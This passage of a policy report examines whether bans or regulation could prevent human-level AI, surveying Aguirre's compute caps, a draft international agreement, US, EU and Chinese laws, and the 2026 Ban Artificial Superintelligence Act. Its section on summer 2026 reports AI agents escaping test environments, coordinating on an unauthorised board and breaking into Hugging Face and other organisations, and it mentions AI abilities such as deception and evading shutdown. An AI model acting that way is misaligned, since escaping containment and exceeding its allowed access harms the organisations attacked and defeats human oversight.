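The rule-breaking argument still counts against prevention, because prevention requires every capable developer to obey. If three developers could build human-level AI, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all three obey is 73%. With thirty developers it is only 4%, so a ban could fail as the number of developers grows, even if each is as likely to obey as before.

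### Is the race inevitable?

Grace objects to the idea that technology follows a fixed path. She lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed drastically, including nuclear power and the genetic modification of humans. Her best example of weak economic forces doesn't involve regulation. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This suggests that even when the need is huge, the prospect of profit doesn't guarantee that somebody will develop a technology promptly.

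She also thinks that people picture coordination too narrowly, as a world government or a treaty that everyone wants to break. Countries with very different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions without a central agreement, because they had similar interests or influenced one another. And if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

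In a 2023 article for Time, Grace addressed the worry that a pause by a safer lab would leave the future to a more reckless one. In one example from a model she had built the year before, AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a rival puts all its effort into speed. A developer that puts all its effort into safety gives up any chance of finishing first, but half the benefit of its safety work goes to the rival. In this example, the developer should still choose safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI. Grace says that the model is flawed in many ways, and the inputs are guesses. But it does show that a rival's decision to race is not enough by itself to justify racing too.

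She returned to this in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that although companies are plainly racing, this doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside by watching its neighbours do the same.

Others have disputed the stronger claim from Mechanize. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, grants that humanity isn't very coordinated now but says it could become more so, and that a coordinated civilisation could choose among technologies. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can at least influence which technologies come first. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, see prominent disputes about AI's future as largely philosophical disagreements about how technology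 changes, rather than about material facts. That may be true of the dispute over the Mechanize essay, but whether a rival can detect a secret training run is a factual question.

The best reply to Grace is that restraint is common, but her examples are not close enough to AI. Goertzel and Pitt had already pointed out that nuclear power had a relatively modest economic benefit, belonged to one sector, could be clearly defined by regulators, and posed immediate dangers. AI is useful almost everywhere and hard to define, and its worst dangers are still predictions. A government may also sincerely believe that it is in the first game above rather than the second, and showing it a better payoff table won't help unless it accepts the numbers.

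This argument gets stronger over time. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world with AI two years after the leading developer can. He thinks that even if all the powerful developers refrained, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

Grace concedes that people probably won't avoid AGI forever and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, although she suspects that regulation often causes longer delays. She argues that a delay is still worth having, partly because public opinion can change fast and an extra year may lead people to agree to another. Preventing AGI would require people to keep agreeing to more years indefinitely.

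## The case that only a ban written for the purpose could stop it

The objection that somebody will build human-level AI anyway is strongest against rules with gaps, such as a law that binds only one country or exempts its army. A third group accepts this and concludes that governments would have to close the gaps deliberately. Its members claim that governments should ban the most advanced AI, usually because it could escape human control and kill everyone, and that they could do so effectively. Much of the debate is about whether governments should impose a ban, but only the claim that a ban could be effective bears on whether regulation can prevent human-level AI.

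Governments may not choose to prevent human-level AI even if they could. Suppose a ban would have a 90% chance of working if the United States and China adopted it, but there is only a 5% chance that they will. The chance that the ban prevents human-level AI would then be only 4.5%, even though its supporters would be right that prevention is possible.

### Aguirre's limits on computing

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He first published his case for a ban in 2023. In a revised version, *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), he argues in seven steps that people should not build general-purpose AI that outperforms them. The first six steps cover how near such systems are, how dangerous they would be and how little people would lose without them. Only the last covers feasibility, where he argues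 that stopping would be difficult but "much more viable than it might seem".

Aguirre proposes two hard limits. One caps the computation used to train a single neural network, the kind of program behind the leading models, because more training computation has reliably produced more capable models. The other caps how fast a trained network can run, because a machine that thinks only as well as a person could still do far more work by thinking faster. In a longer essay, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he suggests, as examples, limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running. The running limit is generous, since Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, needed 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to process text as fast as a person. At 10^20, it could process as much text as at least 10,000 people.

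A training cap is easy to dodge if it covers only the final run. A developer could train an enormous model, use it to write training data for a small one, and declare only the small one. Aguirre therefore counts every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the training of any model that produced its data. He doesn't count trial models that developers test and discard, so a company could still run extensive experiments to learn how to build more capable models under the cap.

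He also describes how governments could introduce the limits:

1. The American government asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to halt any training run that might exceed the cap. It warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow.
2. Within about a year, developers must register runs above 10^25 operations, and chip makers must build in controls. Any linked cluster that can perform 10^18 operations a second needs regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. A cluster of exactly that speed would take about 32 years to reach 10^27 operations, so smaller ones pose little threat to the cap.
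3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries that stay out have restricted access to the best chips.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, which agrees limits with the member countries. These limits then have legal force in each country.

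The agency can lower the limits as algorithms improve, and without this power the cap would soon fail. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement is much stricter, cite evidence that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in five years a cap of 10^27 operations would allow a level of capability that now takes about 2.4 × 10^29. To keep the cap equally strict, the agency would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^24.

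Below the caps, Aguirre relies partly on liability. Anyone who built or ran a system that combined high generality, capability and autonomy would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability would apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, that use at most a tenth of the capped computation, or that have approved evidence of safety. The difference would push companies towards tools that people control. Liability wouldn't stop a developer who expected the profits to exceed the damages, and it is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody able to sue.

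It is unclear whether Aguirre's rules would prevent human-level AI. He writes that AGI, meaning AI that combines strong generality, autonomy and intelligence, must not be built, but he accepts general systems of roughly human ability that remain under human control. However, his table of risk levels would let developers train even an AGI if it stayed below the caps and a national authority approved their safety plan. To release it, they would also have to guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set level.

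### The draft international agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft starts with the United States and China forming an Executive Council, on which each has a veto. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt worldwide, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect that the two countries could bring in nearly every other state, with sanctions if necessary.

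The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's example. A run of that size costs about $1.4 million in chip rental, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used three times as many operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers must disclose their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People can keep using existing models but can't train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

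Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Enforcement would depend on whether inspectors could find hidden chips.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on hardware until ordinary computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, worth roughly two years of normal progress. The restrictions cover:

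- better ways to train general-purpose AI
- ways to train it across scattered sites or to evade the thresholds
- better AI chips and better ways to make them

An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Under the draft agreement, members can't sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that refuse to join. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, members can impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they can sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. The draft rules out using these measures as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. A state with nuclear weapons would find such threats hard to believe, so the plan depends on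 those states wanting the agreement themselves.

Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not exist. They also assumed that existing models could not yet contribute much to AI research. That assumption is weaker now that METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research. A halt might now have to restrict how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues say that limits on use would be much harder to verify.

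Although the draft names superintelligence as its target, it is meant to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. If the ban worked, it would therefore prevent human-level AI until governments lifted it, potentially for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), also covers both, because it uses AGI, human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence as names for the same kind of technology.

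### The Statement on Superintelligence and Miotti's case

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists in the field agree that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The proposed ban is therefore a moratorium. The statement does not specify who would decide when both conditions are met.

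More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it, and the count later passed 71,000. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signatory. Hinton had refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause because he thought China would carry on. His support for the 2025 statement shows that he wants a ban on superintelligence, though he may not expect one to work.

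Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, has said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If he got this figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, he counted undecided respondents as opponents.

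Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has a low opinion of ordinary regulation, like the sceptics. In June 2026 he argued in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that safety tests before release and export controls fall far short, because companies are trying to build systems that no human would control. In September he added that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop others from building it. The coalition would rely on bilateral agreements, deterrence and the West's control over advanced chips rather than on a global regulator.

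Miotti claims that governments can act quickly and cites Britain, where more than 70 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence three days after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about extinction. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a similar bill. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments accept higher economic costs once they see a technology as a security matter. A ban is then more likely if they fear the technology itself, but less likely if they fear falling behind a rival.

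Philip Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026) that an international agreement is possible because no country gains from losing control of its own military systems. Tegmark similarly argues that China's leaders would not allow a company to build something that could overthrow them. Both arguments give governments a reason to ban AI they can't control, but much less reason to ban human-level AI, which a government may expect to control and find extremely useful.

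Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's June article, calls proposals like his "unrealistic and ineffectual". It mostly argues that superintelligence is unlikely to threaten humanity and that advanced AI could help people survive other dangers, such as new viruses. These are reasons not to want a ban, and even if they are right, governments that did want one might still be able to enforce it.

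The proposals differ in how they would affect human-level AI:

| Proposal | What it forbids | Effect on human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training or running models above set amounts of computation | Developers need a licence below the caps |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research that makes general AI more capable | Stops it while the agreement lasts |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence, until two conditions hold | Allows it |
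| Miotti | Superintelligence | Allows it |

A ban on superintelligence could still stop human-level AI in practice if lawmakers left a large safety margin. The draft agreement leaves one because nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence.

### Whether a law can define the target

Dean Ball, a former government adviser, debated the statement with Tegmark in 2025 in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Liron Shapira. Ball mainly objected that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any workable definition would also forbid things people want. He imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences and AI research itself, and is better than anyone at law and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous. He feared that in practice a government would decide some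 future version of GPT was too frightening and ban that.

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that their systems won't cause them. Drug companies already have to provide evidence about side effects without knowing in advance what they will be. He also said that the statement was deliberately vague because it was meant to show that people want a ban, just as people agreed on banning child pornography before experts settled the legal details.

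Ball pointed out that this was now a licensing system rather than a ban. He argued that regulators usually ask for positive evidence, such as what an engine part is made of, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. The equivalent evidence is hard to specify for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark also sometimes spoke of safety checks before a company launches a system. Like the drug rules in Klee's comparison, these would not stop a company from building human-level AI for its own use.

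Human-level AI may be easier to define than superintelligence, since people provide a standard for comparison. Tegmark cited a definition of AGI he had worked on, under which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can score it, so regulators can't use a test of this kind to decide which training runs to forbid.

The draft agreement avoids this problem by regulating computation. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test. But it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a court would only need to know how many operations the developer used.

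This makes a ban possible to write, but it would have the drawback Ball predicted, because it would also forbid his harmless mathematician if training that AI took too much computation. In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026), the commentator Sam Raus repeats the complaint about definitions and warns that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all. If he is right, the ban would also stop human-level AI wherever governments enforced it. Raus doubts that China would comply.

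### Who would hold the power

Ball also thinks that a ban could produce a monopoly. He argues that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so governments would have to authorise some group to do so. That group, perhaps a global cartel of governments, would then control the technology. He thinks licensing makes his worst fear more likely, a tyranny in which a few people hold power, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges and everyone else has little say.

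He expects regulators to go beyond their original purpose too. He wouldn't worry much about the result if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether a new model would take over the world. But he thinks a panel that included unions and other interested groups might block a beneficial model because it threatened jobs. This tendency would help someone who wants to prevent human-level AI, since nearly everyone's job would be threatened by a system that could do it.

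Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, since it concentrates AI chips and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Under their plan, chips can stay privately owned, and several countries share control over the rules.

This partly answers Ball's fear of a monopoly, because nobody would be allowed to build superintelligence during the halt. But one of their suggested conditions for ending the halt is a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. That is close to the cartel Ball fears, although it would come later and under more supervision.

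The concentration of power also makes it harder to get other countries to join. At first, only the United States and China would have a veto over rules that govern every large group of AI chips in the member states. Britain, France, India and Russia would have to accept inspections under rules they could not block. The draft allows the council to admit more members, but the council can act only by consensus, so each new member could block a cut in the training limits.

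## Whether any law in force or under debate forbids building it

None of the main AI laws in Europe, the United States or China forbids a company to build human-level AI. They set procedures for developers to follow, and most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model, so they restrict models kept in-house much less. A bill before the US Congress, however, would halt large training runs and permanently ban some kinds of system.

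| Law | Developers it covers | Main duties | Main exemptions | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, tests, risk reduction, incident reports | Military and national security uses, scientific research, work before release | No, but it can keep a model off the market |
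| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Published safety framework, incident reports | Most duties spare developers with revenue of $500 million or less | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety framework, incident reports | Smaller developers | No |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, registration of algorithms, control of content | Research and products not offered to the public | No, but regulators can suspend a service |

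### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has the strongest powers of these laws. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but it doesn't ban any level of general ability. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document how they made it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before training ends, but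 the developer doesn't need its permission to continue.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to make it safer, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

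All of this gives the Commission power over who can sell a model in Europe, but not over who can train one. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, as well as models made only for scientific research. Its preamble also says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A company could therefore build human-level AI and use it for its own research. Klee's comparison with drugs has the same gap.

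### American state laws and China's rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, which partly closes the gap in the European law. Every developer the law covers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

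The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so one maximum penalty would add less than 1% to that cost. The state can learn that a company has built something dangerous, but SB 53 doesn't create a licence that the state could refuse or revoke.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also forbade developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it didn't forbid training one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely, and the amendments removed the ban on deployment.

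California came closer to regulating training itself in 2024, with SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Texas forbids developing some AI, but only if the developer intends certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination. A company that builds human-level AI to sell office work does not intend those harms. States that want stricter rules may also have to fight the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to make some federal funding depend on whether a state has such laws.

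China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services for the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Providers are also responsible for keeping forbidden content out of their models' output. The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and they encourage innovation. They give the state firm control over what a chatbot can tell citizens but don't limit how capable it may be. This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that Chinese officials who fear losing control of AI will supervise it rather than stop it.

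### American bills on testing and data centres

The threshold in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is also 10^26 operations. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a compulsory programme to test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for refusing to comply at $1 million or more a day. A developer that refused for 100 days would owe at least $100 million, most of the cost of the chips for a run at the threshold. The fine is a much stronger incentive to comply than California's, but a developer that took part in the testing could go on building.

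Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, and as chips improve, they could do more training there by replacing the old ones. The bill would therefore slow frontier developers without limiting what models they can build.

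### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders went further on 23 September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary freeze.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence while preparing it. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would have banned human-level AI outright. The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*,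 instead covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity.

An AI that did everything exactly as well as people would fall outside the first part of this definition. But today's models beat most people at some tasks and fail at others. By the time a model matched people at its weakest tasks, it would probably be far better than them at many others. A court could decide that it exceeded human performance in most domains, even if it only just matched them at a few tasks.

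The bill is more likely to cover human-level AI through its ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify a system's own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself.

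Human cognitive work includes weapons design, hacking and AI research, so an AI that could do nearly all of it would have several of the banned abilities unless its developer had managed to remove them. Under the bill, a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might be allowed to keep an AI that could do the work of accountants, lawyers and teachers but not of AI researchers. Such an AI would be slightly short of human level but capable enough to transform the economy.

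The same clause might also cover some existing models, since several carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in the summer of 2026. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The clause's reach would depend largely on whether courts counted abilities that a model has but normally refuses to use.

The bill's freeze is simpler to apply. It would stop the development of systems above 10^25 operations until the new department was running and had rules for reviewing them. In the EU, a developer who passes the same threshold only has to do more paperwork.

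Like Aguirre's cap, a freeze at a fixed threshold would weaken as algorithms improved. The president, who would choose the department's secretary, could also end the freeze by appointing someone to write lenient rules quickly, or prolong it by letting the work proceed slowly.

After the freeze, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Tom's Guide says they would also need authorisation to develop it. The department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or made unusable. Unlike the European law, this licensing system could stop human-level AI from being built even if the company never meant to sell it.

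The penalties would be harder than a fine for a rich company to treat as a cost of doing business. The government could dissolve a company that broke the law and seize its assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Company decision-makers who violated the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting on their own. The threat of prison is likely to deter a chief executive more than a fine paid with shareholders' money. HK01 reports that other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

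Sanders and Casar apply the ban to any "person or entity", and their summary mentions no exemption for the armed forces. But American courts generally presume that the word "person" in a statute doesn't include the government, so unless the law clearly covers federal agencies, the Pentagon might be able to argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. The law would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against foreign projects, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. On its own, it would therefore probably delay human-level AI rather than prevent it.

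Britain has a similar bill, ControlAI's, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Like the American bill, it targets superintelligence, so its effect on human-level AI would depend on how broadly it defined superintelligence. It is unlikely to pass without government support, and the British government's AI update of 7 September lists no bill on frontier AI.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

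Klee predicted that an AI accident would frighten the public and bring on a crackdown. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions by themselves, escaped from an isolated environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

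Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators and got into the systems of real organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. OpenAI admitted that its agents had accessed four public services besides Hugging Face. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

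These incidents were much less serious than the accidents in Klee's scenarios, and none is known to have killed anyone. But they are close to what he had in mind, because AI systems did real damage that nobody had ordered. They also exposed a weakness in laws that apply only once a product is released. The models escaped during tests, so such laws would not have prevented the break-ins.

### How the American government responded

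The break-ins quickly changed the debate in Congress. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, citing the break-ins as a reason for it. That month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some AI company employees publicly supported the ban, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer.

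President Trump, by contrast, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He may not have meant superintelligence in the technical sense, because in the same speech he proposed replacing "artificial" with "super", saying that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. But he also said he wouldn't stifle the technology's growth, and Roll Call quotes him describing AI as a race with China that the United States must win.

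Trump's administration has relied on voluntary measures. An order he signed in June, before the break-ins, created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. He also announced an "AI Force" to lead federal policy and in October named Jay Clayton to run it.

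So far, the first part of Klee's prediction has held up better than the rest. An accident alarmed the public, and politicians took up the issue. But the bills that would impose heavy rules have stayed in committee, and the federal measures adopted don't require any developer to slow down.

Congress's failure to pass binding rules between July and December is only weak evidence against Klee's view, because five months is a short time in which to expect a major law. Suppose that someone who shares his view would have given such rules a 25% chance of passing by December, and a sceptic would have given them 2%. Since none passed, the odds in favour of Klee's view should be multiplied by 0.75/0.98, or about 0.77. A reader who thought the two views equally likely in July should now give Klee's about 43%.

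His comparison with Three Mile Island also overlooks that the United States already had a Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1979, which could withhold reactor licences after the accident without a new law. The country has no equivalent agency for AI. A frightened public would first have to persuade Congress and the president to create one, and the president is currently opposed.

### What the new Congress could pass

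The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, HK01 reports. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, a co-sponsor of the ban, called for a pause in advanced AI development to be a priority on the first day of the new Congress, in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts the Democrats' numbers at 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 of the 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If every Democratic senator supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have already been pushing for action on AI.

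Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Wiblin's figures, if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would also need a quarter of Republican senators (11 of 44) and just over a fifth of Republican representatives (40 of 185). Landes warns that Democrats may not unite behind a bill with 20-year prison sentences. If five Democratic senators voted against it, supporters would need 16 Republican senators, more than a third.

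Trump's term runs until January 2029, so his veto may be the main legal obstacle to preventing human-level AI if it would otherwise arrive by 2028, but matters much less if it would arrive in 2040, after several more elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that possible 2028 presidential candidates were already publishing AI plans in September.

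Congress could enact some measures over Trump's opposition by attaching them to a bill he can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, or by passing measures popular enough for it to override his veto. Wiblin suggests stronger export controls, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and "kill switches". Nearly all of these are process rules or restrictions on China.

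One of Wiblin's suggestions could stop training runs in the United States, at least for a while. He thinks China may be stealing the parameters of American models, and Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful ones. Congress could do this without voting for a ban on AI, and the measure would appeal to people who want to beat China. But if the standard were high enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, companies might need years to meet it. The requirement would only delay human-level AI, since companies could resume training once they met the standard.

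### What voters want

Public opinion is no obstacle to strict rules. Wiblin cites polls in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development.

These answers don't show how much voters would give up to stop AI. Wiblin himself thinks AI was at most the fourth or fifth largest cause of the backlash that gave the Democrats their victory. A senator can disagree with most voters about AI and still keep their support if those voters care more about prices. Someone who wants safety rules that slow AI may still want it to reach human level eventually, particularly if it might cure diseases.

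Voters have been more willing to act on data centres near their homes. About 45 local measures were on the ballot in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to a Tom's Hardware count cited by Landes. People were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Unlike the White House accord, these measures can be legally binding, but a company that can't build in one county can look for another.

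If such votes became common enough, they could still work like Heninger's regulatory ratchet, because developers who need so much power can't easily hide from a hostile electorate or split the work among small sites. For now, the measures are local, and the companies can choose among many states and countries.

Wiblin expects that overcoming the veto will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in, such as an attack that disables critical infrastructure, a rogue AI that nobody can fully shut down, or a pandemic caused by an AI. He argues that lawmakers have so far tried to make AI safer while interfering with companies as little as possible, but that an angry public might demand the opposite after a disaster. He urges people to draft good laws in advance, because there may be only days or weeks to pass them.

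That is close to Klee's prediction, though Wiblin wants a different result. Wiblin expects the public to rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence", and he wants to slow the race while models are around the human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. A law written for that purpose would take effect around the time human-level AI already exists.

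## Whether well-resourced developers obey the rules

A ban on human-level AI would work only if the richest developers obeyed it or authorities could force them to. No country has such a ban, so this is untested. The evidence comes from rules that are much easier to obey, such as a duty to publish a safety plan or to get a permit for a power plant. A company that follows those rules might still break one that would end its main business.

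When people say that a company broke the rules, they may mean a law or only a voluntary commitment, which carries no legal penalty. Breaking a voluntary commitment is poor evidence of how the same company would treat a criminal statute. Companies can also avoid a rule lawfully, by lobbying against it, challenging it in court, moving their work or keeping a product out of a country, and this can weaken the rule as much as breaking it would.

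### Promises made to governments

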